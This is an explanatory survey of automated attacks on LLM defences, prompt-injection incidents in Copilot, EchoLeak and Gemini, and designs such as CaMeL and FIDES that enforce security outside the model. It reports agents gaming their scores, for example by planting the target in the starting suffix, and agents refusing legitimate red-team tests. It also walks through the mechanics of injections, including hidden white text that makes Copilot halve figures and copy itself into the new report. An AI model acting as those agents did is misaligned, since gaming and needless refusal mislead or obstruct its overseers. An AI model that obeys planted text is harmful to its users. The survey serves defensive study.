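The best agent got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

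The 21% result is now old, and the gap between it and the 100% does not measure progress, because *Claudini*'s agents started with working models, working attack programs and a score for each change they made, while Carlini and colleagues' agents had to build most of that themselves. Many of the latter failed before they could start attacking.

### A minimum test for defences

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defence should have to survive an agent-run search of this kind. They argue that if a defence fails, its developers' claims of robustness are not credible.

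The proposal is a sound way to reject defences, but a pass is much harder to interpret. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence whose developers tried AutoDojo, an automated attack, on agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. AutoDojo barely improved on AgentDojo's original attacks, so the developers left it out of their results. If they had reported it as the required test, a defence could have passed without facing a strong attack. A pass would mean more if developers also had to show that the same search, with the same budget, breaks an undefended model or a defence known to be weak.

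Someone also has to check how the agent got its score. GPT-5.5 put the random target into the starting suffix, which cut the loss on new targets to 0.04 without improving the search. On Meta-SecAlign, that version did worse than the tuned earlier methods. In another run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and trying one random starting point after another. Tests on new targets showed that it was not making progress.

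*Claudini*'s attack also needs the model's parameters, which most outsiders do not have for commercial products, so the 100% is not a good estimate of the danger to ChatGPT or Claude. Suffixes built on one model can work on another, but not reliably. In 2023, Zou and colleagues built suffixes on open models that succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. Needing the parameters is much less of a problem for the proposed test, because a developer has those of its own model and anyone can download an open one.

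Forcing a model to print one word also does no harm in itself. An attacker can give the search any target text, including a command that sends a file, but the model must then produce a longer text exactly, including the right address, and each extra token is another chance to fail. The 50 cases therefore show that an attacker can override the training, but not how often an attacker could make an agent do damage.

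*Heads of Security* (2026) partly answers this. The researchers used *Claudini*'s loop, driven by GPT-5.6 Sol, to attack their own defence against prompt injection. After each run, they turned the suffix back into ordinary text, gave it to the defended model, and carried out whatever tool call the model produced. They fixed the suffix length, computing budget, random starting point and test of success, which ruled out the shortcuts that *Claudini*'s agents had taken. They also kept 100 test cases hidden from the agent and used them once, after choosing the final program. The successful branch of programs descended from the one Kimi had written for *Claudini*, which was therefore useful beyond the original experiment.

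The cost seems manageable for a company. Panfilov and colleagues ran their agents on ordinary subscriptions costing $200 for Claude Code, $100 for OpenAI's Codex and $20 for OpenCode, which ran Kimi. Each run also needed five A100 graphics processors. GPT-5.5's experiments averaged about 19 minutes each, so 100 of them would take about 32 hours. The final tests on the 70B model used a more powerful processor for each case. The total is small compared with the cost of training such a model, but it could be a serious expense for a small university group.

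Agents may also refuse to run tests. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026), Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, co-author of a paper by the security firm Dreadnode, says he has seen agents turn down legitimate tests because the underlying model judged the request harmful. A developer who reports that an agent found no weaknesses should therefore also report whether it carried out the tests.

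### Searching without the parameters

Agents can run a similar loop on a product whose parameters they cannot access. *AutoRISE* (2026) has an agent rewrite an attack program, and reports that the resulting strategies worked on five model families for under $120. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) describes a cheap open model that writes attack strategies as Python code and tests them on a more capable closed model.

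In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a system called AHA to attack Claude Code and Codex, each running on three different models. Before writing an attack, AHA has to state why the attack should work and what evidence would prove that explanation wrong. One explanation was that an agent may accept a series of edits, each harmless by itself, that together remove a security check. AHA keeps an explanation only after at least three tests confirm it. It then gets one attempt at each new case, with no further search.

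AHA succeeded in 47.0% of new cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. But simply replaying the attacks published with each benchmark succeeded in about 37%, which is a harder comparison:

| Benchmark | Claude Code, published attacks | Claude Code, AHA | Codex, published attacks | Codex, AHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 65.2% | 77.4% | 54.8% | 74.8% |
| AgentDyn | 10.7% | 25.0% | 5.4% | 20.2% |
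| DTap | 48.6% | 47.6% | 37.1% | 36.7% |

AHA was clearly better on two benchmarks and no better on DTap.

The explanations also help with repairs because each one identifies the condition that lets the attack work, which a stored attack text does not. When Mao and colleagues changed those conditions, the attack success rate on AgentHazard fell by 41 percentage points, and the repairs beat the strongest general defence by about 14 points.

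### Agents that write defences

Other teams have automated the defence too. *CoDeL* (2026) alternates between searching for attacks and training the agent to resist them. Its search records which injections have worked on each task and moves away from those the agent has learned to reject. *CAITLYN* (2026) has agents write new defences when new injections appear. In one test, an attacker who could read four of these defences had up to five tries at rewording each attack, and 38 rewordings got through. CAITLYN used those 38 to update its defences, which its developers say quickly closed the gaps. An attacker who can read the updated defences could start rewording attacks again.

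In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results, whereas the library of human work made a large difference in *Claudini*. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents could search the literature themselves.

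## Repeated repairs to Microsoft Copilot for Word

Rewording also defeated two repairs to Copilot for Word, the AI assistant in Microsoft's word processor. On 6 March 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, told Microsoft that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot falsify a report and copy the instructions into it, so that the falsified report could affect the next one in the same way. Microsoft blocked his wording in April and upgraded the underlying model in July, but each time he soon had the attack working again.

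Microsoft later said it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", while Måløy maintained that the weakness was still open. Both statements can be true, because blocking an exploit does not necessarily remove the vulnerability behind it.

### How the injection copies itself

The attacker types instructions in small white letters on a white page, where a reader won't see them, and shares the document. Word removes colour and font size before it passes the text to the model, so the model reads the instructions like any other sentence. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out that the attacker needs no access to the victim's account. The victim may not even have to choose the file. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that one mode of Copilot searches the user's OneDrive storage for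 relevant material and can find the document by itself.

In Måløy's demonstration, the hidden text instructed Copilot to halve every financial figure in the quarterly report it was drafting. It also instructed Copilot to copy the hidden text into the new report, again in white, and described this as routine source tracking and formatting. Copilot did both without telling the user. The new report then carried the injection, so the attack continued to work after the original file was gone.

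Måløy calls this an AI worm, after the programs that spread from computer to computer, but it cannot spread without help. Somebody has to use each infected document in another Copilot session. Suppose that people use an infected document in $m$ later sessions on average, and that the injection copies itself in a share $p$ of them. Each carrier then produces

$$R = mp$$

new carriers on average, and the chain dies out if $R$ is below 1. With four sessions per document, a copying rate of 60% gives 2.4 new carriers and a rate of 20% gives 0.8. A repair that only made the copying unreliable could therefore end the spread, although any single draft might still contain false figures. Press reports on the attack give no success rates, so it is unclear whether either of Microsoft's repairs had this effect.

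### What the repairs changed

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. In early April it released a reworked version of Copilot's document-editing feature. Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but a different wording worked that same week. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Microsoft opened a second case a day after he told the company. The April repair changed software around the model, but its only known effect was to block the wording Microsoft had already seen.

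On 14 July Microsoft tried to repair Copilot for Word by upgrading its model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but by the next day Måløy had broken this repair too. The Next Web reports that his reworded attack worked on the newer GPT-5.6, while iTnews and TechRadar write that he broke the repair "using GPT-5.6", which could also mean that he used it to write the new wording. If the attack did work on GPT-5.6, it succeeded against a generation of models that OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

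Microsoft confirmed the original behaviour in March, but the claim that the attack survived both repairs rests mainly on Måløy's own tests. Microsoft did open a second case, which suggests that it took the reworded version seriously. Måløy worked quickly in July, but he had already spent months on this attack, and a newcomer might have needed much longer.

Måløy thinks no repair of this kind can be complete, because the model has to read a stranger's text to judge whether it is an attack, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement ("the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection"). Adding a second model to screen documents only moves the problem, because that model has to read the same text.

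This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee from a model that reads hostile text. It does not show how often a screening model would fail, and it does not apply to checks that never interpret the text. For example, Word could discard anything a reader cannot see before the model receives the document, much as the image-reading repair by Boucher and colleagues did with hidden characters. That would again block only hidden instructions, and few people would notice visible ones on page 70 of an annual report.

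Microsoft made a repair closer to this kind in Outlook. Måløy had found that an outside email could make Outlook Copilot shift meeting times in a daily summary, slip internal material into a reply to the attacker, or use a fabricated tool result to report that the organisation was under cyberattack. According to Microsoft, the repair isolates untrusted messages before Copilot receives them. It treats messages as untrusted if they came from outside the organisation, so rewording the email should not be enough to get past that step. However, the repair depends on a setting that tags external senders, which an administrator may have to switch on. A message from a colleague's hijacked account would presumably carry no tag.

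He had also shown that a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when the user asked for a summary. The memory persisted across sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft repaired this for all customers, who did not need to do anything. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Microsoft's repairs addressed both earlier findings but not the wider class of attacks that includes the Word attack.

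### EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw

Some injections depend on a step that ordinary software can block. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported one such attack, called EchoLeak, to Microsoft. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's emails, files and chats. A single email from an outsider could make the assistant leak internal data without the victim clicking on anything.

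Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Planted instructions make the assistant look up private data and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. When a browser requests that address, the data goes with the request. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, show that the email carrying these instructions had to get past several safeguards, including Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections and a filter that removed links.

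Willison calls the three conditions behind such thefts the "lethal trifecta". The assistant has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. A developer can prevent the theft by removing any one of them. For example, if the assistant's output cannot reach an unknown server, the theft fails even when the model obeys the attacker. A developer cannot stop the Word attack this way, because the damage is in the document the user asked for, and the feature is meant to copy material from a source into a draft.

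Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, and Field Effect, a security company, found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence. This statement doesn't show whether Microsoft blocked the route by which data could leak, improved the classifier, or did both.

The Gemini calendar flaw leaked data by a different route. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that researchers at Miggo Security sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions took effect only when the victim asked Gemini, Google's assistant, an ordinary question about the day's meetings. Gemini summarised the victim's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the victim a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker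 could see the new event. A filter on links to unknown servers would have missed this, since the data never left Google Calendar.

| Weakness | Part that the repair changed | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Word, April 2026 | The editing feature around the model | Blocked the submitted wording; another worked the same week |
| Copilot for Word, July 2026 | The model | Måløy had a working attack by the next day |
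| Outlook Copilot, 2026 | Software that handles email before the model reads it | Protects customers who tag external senders |
| EchoLeak, May 2025 | Microsoft's servers, component not specified | Stopped the reported attack |
| Gemini calendar, January 2026 | Not specified | Google addressed the reported attack |

The last two rows are weaker evidence of success than they look. The Word repairs are known to have failed only because Måløy tried new wordings after each one. A repair that nobody has attacked again may be sound, or it may only have blocked the reported version of the attack.

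### CVE numbers and severity scores

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each recorded flaw a number so that vendors, customers and researchers know they mean the same one. Organisations authorised by the catalogue assign the numbers, and Microsoft does so for its own products. Flaws that a developer could fix independently normally get separate numbers. The number does not indicate how serious a flaw is or whether a repair works. Måløy's Outlook finding is CVE-2026-55145, but iTnews gives no number for the Word attack.

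For seriousness, the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. When a flaw does its damage only within the component that contains it, version 3.1 adds two quantities and rounds up to one decimal place:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42\,[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times V \times K \times P \times U$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. $V$ is higher if the attack can be carried out over a network, $K$ if it is simple, $P$ if it needs no account or privileges, and $U$ if it needs no action from the victim.

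STAR Labs' *Outlook Copilot* (2026) lists the ratings for CVE-2026-55145, which include high damage to confidentiality ($C = 0.56$), low damage to integrity ($I = 0.22$) and none to availability. The attacker needs low privileges ($P = 0.62$) and some action by the victim ($U = 0.62$). With $V = 0.85$ and $K = 0.77$, these ratings give an impact of 4.22 and an exploitability of 2.07, which produce the published score of 6.3 ("medium").

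Two of these ratings are debatable. An outsider who sends an email does not obviously need any privileges, and a victim who asks for a summary of the day has done nothing related to the attack. Changing either rating to "none" raises the score to 7.1, which counts as "high", and changing both raises it to 8.2. EchoLeak received a score of 9.3 and a rating of "Critical", according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

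A similar disagreement arose over CVE-2026-42824, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws to steal emails and security codes. The security company Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026).

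CVSS also has no metric for how often an attack works. It does account for repairs, multiplying the score by 0.95 when there is an "official fix." That factor and another of 0.94, for an exploit that exists only as a demonstration, lower the Outlook flaw's score to 5.7. But someone has to decide whether a fix exists, and that was disputed for the Word attack in July.

Microsoft has its own severity rules for AI flaws, which it announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss reports in common terms. As these rules stood in late 2024, Microsoft sorted prompt injections by their consequences:

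- Critical: the attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything.
- Important: the attacker can do the same, but the user has to take some action, such as clicking a link.
- Content-related issue: the attacker can only influence what the model writes. Microsoft assesses these reports separately, under its principles for responsible AI.

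The same three levels apply to adversarial examples, so a reworded review that fools a sentiment classifier would be a content issue, no matter how reliably the trick worked. Copying a model from its answers is Critical if the model is confidential and the copy is functionally equivalent. The copies of translation models that Wallace and colleagues made might have qualified as Critical, but the mistranslations they found with those copies probably would not have.

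Microsoft treats the rules as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. That may be why it rated the Outlook flaw only "Moderate". The rules would otherwise make the flaw "Important", because it could expose internal data after some action by the user.

Jailbreaks don't fit any of this well, because the user is the attacker and other users may lose nothing. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, on 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed a separate severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

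### One recurring flaw or many errors

Måløy argues that two repairs "did not close the class". All the wordings that worked depend on the mixing of instructions and data that Greshake and colleagues described, so on this view Microsoft should treat them as one open design flaw.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a blog post about other weaknesses in Copilot, agrees that indirect prompt injection has no deterministic fix. It argues that developers should instead assume an injection will succeed and limit what an agent can do. The post also gives a small example of a repair aimed at the wording of a request. Copilot would not reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in English but would print it in German. Microsoft later blocked the German version. Copilot also refused to list its tools, but it listed them when the researcher asked for the list in an XML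 file.

Vendors mostly start from a flaw's consequences. Language models often make mistakes, and a security team that opened a case for every bad answer would have little time for data thefts. Security teams therefore ask whether an attacker has crossed a security boundary, a limit the system is supposed to enforce, such as the rule that outsiders cannot read a company's mail.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, make similar distinctions. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded the content of a model's answers unless the report also showed a verifiable security impact. Google launched a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It excluded jailbreaks and objectionable content but accepted attacks that changed a victim's account or leaked sensitive data, which would cover the calendar flaw. Anthropic went further in 2024 by inviting researchers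 to report universal jailbreaks, methods that repeatedly get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, though a single bad answer would still not qualify.

Requiring a boundary keeps the workload manageable, but the vendor usually decides where it is. The Hacker News describes flaws in Google's Vertex AI cloud service that the security company XM Cyber says let someone with minimal permissions take over highly privileged accounts. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

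Microsoft wrote in June 2026 that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary", as The Next Web notes. One could infer that an attacker who gets a model to ignore its instructions has not crossed a security boundary. If so, something other than the prompt has to stop a stranger's document from rewriting a user's report. After two repairs, Måløy still found nothing in Copilot for Word that did so reliably.

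The halved figures are hard to classify under Microsoft's written rules. Read literally, the rules would make this a content issue, because an attacker who changes the numbers in a draft has only influenced the model's output. But false figures in a financial report violate the system's integrity and can do more harm than a leaked list of meetings. They also differ from ordinary model errors because an outsider chose them. In practice, Microsoft handled the report as a security matter, whatever category it used.

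Tracking the whole class as one flaw would not help customers choose between assistants, because a permanent record that language models can follow instructions in untrusted text would apply to nearly every assistant on the market. A narrower record would be more useful, for example that a source document can change the figures in a Copilot draft without the user's request. It would stay open until a repair had survived new wordings written by someone who knew how the repair worked. The decision to open such a record would rest on the vendors' boundary test, and the decision to close it on Måløy's objection. Designs such as CaMeL, which enforce security outside the model, are meant to make the decision to close depend less on who happened to try which wording.

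### Disclosure without a complete repair

Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately, give the developer time to repair it, usually 90 days, and then publish. For the Word attack, that deadline would have been 4 June, almost six weeks before the second repair. Måløy waited 144 days, including two extra weeks that he offered after breaking the July repair, and published on 28 July while the attack still worked. Aim Labs had followed the more usual order with EchoLeak, publishing in June 2025 after Microsoft had repaired the flaw. Developers can avoid the deadline by finding a weakness first, as OpenAI did with its automated attacker for Atlas.

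Måløy described how the attack works but withheld the exact wording. He argued that organisations could take precautions if they knew of the risk, and that silence would leave them just as exposed. Willison (2026) was not surprised that no repair covered the whole class of attacks. He thought the new element was the deliberate self-copying, since people already hide white text in job applications.

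Withholding the wording probably delays attackers less than withholding the code for a conventional exploit would. An attacker who knows that the method works can try one phrasing after another, and Måløy needed less than a week in April and a day in July. Withholding the wording also prevents outsiders from repeating his tests, so they have to take his word that the attack still works, just as they have to take Microsoft's word that it has dealt with his findings.

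In the meantime, both advise users to distrust documents from unknown sources and to review what Copilot produces. A reader can spot halved figures only by comparing them with the source, so a careful review means checking the numbers one by one. The Next Web remarks that this is "not far from doing the work yourself". Måløy also suggests that Copilot should record in each document which sources it used and what it changed. An organisation could then trace an infected report back to the file that started the chain, though the record would not prevent an injection.

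Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that reports of AI flaws need procedures of their own. They propose standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way of passing each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw. The last proposal suits the Word attack well because many companies sell assistants that read documents, and a private report to Microsoft does not warn the others. The proposed procedures cover safety failures as well as security ones, so a researcher could file a report without first proving that an attack crossed a security boundary.

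## CaMeL, a design that enforces security outside the model

Måløy could get past each of Microsoft's repairs to Word because a stranger's document still went to a model that might obey instructions in it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) assumes that attackers can fool the model and uses ordinary software to limit the consequences. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years and that this paper was an exception.

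### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a proposal by Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to split the assistant's work between two models. That split stops planted text from choosing the assistant's actions, but an attacker can still corrupt the data that goes into a correctly chosen action. CaMeL therefore also tracks the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe three parts:

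- The privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted content. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out every step of the task.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content and returns a value that the program asked for, such as a name or a date. It cannot call any tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a rule that checks the call and the labels, and allows or refuses the action.

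The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm an action, as TechSpot notes.

When a program combines two values, the result has to carry the restrictions of both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual arithmetic for this, which their own Microsoft design, FIDES, uses. If $R$ is the set of people who may read a value and $W$ the set who could have written it, then for a value $z$ made from $x$ and $y$,

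$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y), \qquad W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y).$$

A summary of two documents may be shared only with people allowed to read both, and anyone who could write to either document could have influenced the summary.

### One request, with and without an attack

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the budget to the reviewer named in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program before anything has opened the notes:

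```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the reviewer's email address", notes)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(address, budget)
```

The notes name Bob, and the quarantined model returns his address. The company allows a file to be sent only to people who already have access to it. The user has shared the budget with Bob, so the interpreter sends the email.

Suppose an attacker, Eve, has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to email her all the user's files. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that collects files. At worst, the model returns something useless in place of an address.

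Eve gets further by writing that she is the reviewer. The quarantined model then returns her address, and the program, running as planned, tries to send her the budget. Only the rule stops it, because Eve is not allowed to read the file.

A different rule or a different file would change the result. If the user had never shared the budget with Bob, the rule would also block the legitimate request until the user confirmed it. A rule that accepted only addresses from trusted sources would block emails to both Bob and Eve, since both addresses came from the notes. If the attacker had named Carol, a colleague who may read the budget, the first rule would let the email go to the wrong person.

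### What the design guarantees

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call the first guarantee control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The program fixes which tools can run, in what order and under what conditions, and planted text cannot add a step. Unlike with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, an attacker gains nothing by searching for a wording that produces a new action. The second guarantee is that a value reaches a tool only if that tool's rule allows it.

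Both require the user's request, the developer's instructions, and the output of any tool the developer has marked as trusted to be free of attacks. They also require correct labels, rules that forbid what the organisation wants to forbid, and an interpreter that tracks every value.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One involves programs of this kind, where the balance is secret and everything else starts out public:

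```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

If the balance is high, the third line changes `tmp`, and the interpreter labels `tmp` secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The interpreter allows the email, and the outsider learns that the balance is high. The leak occurs because CaMeL labels a variable only when an assignment to it runs, and the fourth line's assignment to `rich` was skipped.

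CaMeL also lets the privileged model retry after an error, and the software that handles retries sits outside the tracked program. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. These flaws are less alarming than a working injection, because an outsider would need a program with the right structure and outsiders do not write the programs. But they do show that the guarantee depends on the interpreter's code, which has not been mathematically proven correct.

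FIDES has a formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the user's data that look identical to an outsider, written $d_1 =_L d_2$, and let $g$ be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

The same calls therefore have the same public effects, whatever the secrets are. An outsider can still learn something about them from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

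Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and used a computer to prove a stronger property. This property also covers such indirect leaks, but not what an outsider learns from whether a program finishes. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The planner had explicitly approved the use of untrusted data for that payment. When the planner could not give such approvals, the agent resisted every attack but completed fewer tasks.

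### How much useful work remains

Estimates of how many AgentDojo tasks CaMeL completes vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running CaMeL's released code on the whole test suite. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59. Connecting CaMeL to the test required an adapter, which may have caused some of its failures.

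Garby and colleagues, who have a competing design, reran only the banking tasks. With its rules off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of them on GPT-5.2 and 70.8% on MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, it completed 37.5% on each model and blocked every attack in the runs that finished. The rules cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half, not counting any tasks lost by splitting the work between two models.

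Costa and colleagues measured both drawbacks for FIDES. Their table of GPT-4o results includes an ordinary agent, with and without rules. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
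| FIDES, no rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks on average across the four settings, and FIDES with rules completed 50%. An ordinary agent with the same rules completed only 42%, because a single untrusted email restricts everything it does afterwards. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding untrusted values from the planner, which can still refer to them by name. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

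The reports of zero successful attacks should be interpreted cautiously. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company labelling its own data would not know which fields attacks would use. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successes, including ones that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything.

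Much of the lost work consists of tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. If a user says "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app," for example, the agent can't plan the steps until it opens the app. Costa and colleagues count such tasks as 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 42.9% of its Slack tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks.

A planner can sometimes get around this by asking a narrow question. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the latest emails, FIDES can ask the quarantined model whether there is one and allow only a yes or no answer. The planner sees the answer, then passes the meeting's details to the calendar without reading them. An attacker can still invent a meeting, but can affect the plan by only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues did not use these restricted answers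 in their AgentDojo test.

A plan can also remove the protection. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With CaMeL's rules off, the privileged model wrote a program that matched each possible instruction in the file to a tool. Garby and colleagues saw an injection succeed through this program, because the file's contents could determine the action even though the privileged model had never read them.

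### What it costs to run

On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *AttriGuard* (2026) measured averages during attacks and found much higher costs:

| Model | Time per task, undefended | Time, CaMeL | Input tokens, undefended | Input tokens, CaMeL |
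|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 s | 165 s | 11,924 | 126,572 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 s | 105 s | 22,770 | 89,720 |

Both papers present their own defences. A few tasks with many retries would raise an average much more than a median, which may explain part of the difference. An assistant that takes almost three minutes may suit overnight paperwork, but few people would wait that long for an answer about their calendar.

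### Attacks that break no rule

CaMeL would probably not have prevented the halved figures in Måløy's Word attack, because the false numbers would pass as data through a correctly written program. Costa and colleagues give a milder example, in which an email tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The labels would at least record which document the figures came from.

An attacker can also target the user through the assistant's output. Tallam and Miller imagine a PDF containing what looks like a system message about forwarding the file to an outside address. The assistant repeats the message in its summary, and an employee follows it. They suggest scanning the assistant's output for such messages, but the scanner would be another detector, and Nasr and colleagues evaded such detectors in most cases.

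Confirmation requests shift the decision to a person. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. In the budget example, the user would have to notice that Eve's address was not the reviewer's. Tallam and Miller propose letting agents read harmless data freely and requiring the strictest approvals only for irreversible or external actions, so that people see fewer requests.

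A program can leak a secret without passing it to a tool as an argument. For example, if it fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. Errors that occur only for certain secrets and differences in running time can also reveal information. Tallam and Miller recommend capping such loops and making both outcomes take equally long, which would slow the agent further.

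Somebody also has to write the rules, one for each tool, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules unless one team maintains them centrally. CaMeL's rules also examine one tool call at a time, so they cannot naturally express a requirement such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole program before it runs. One of their rules is

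$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every possible path" and "tainted" means influenced by untrusted data. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model rewrites the program. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject safe programs too. And it still cannot catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule against.

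Google has released its research code for CaMeL, and Microsoft has released its own for FIDES. Microsoft's fix for Outlook Copilot applies a simpler form of the same principle, using a single label for outside senders.

### Simpler designs for narrower agents

A company that needs an agent for one job can often use a simpler design than CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

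| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
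| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values by name, without seeing them | Change the values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the removal |

An agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department could use a map-reduce design, in which one model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file classified as an invoice, but could achieve as much by sending a fake invoice.

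Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Their designs provide security by limiting which tasks an agent can do. This matters much less for a customer service bot with three functions than for an assistant that people buy to do a wide range of tasks.

### Steering an agent along its own plan

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write a plan that covered every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner or a login page, while a quarantined model looked at the screen and reported which situation applied. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

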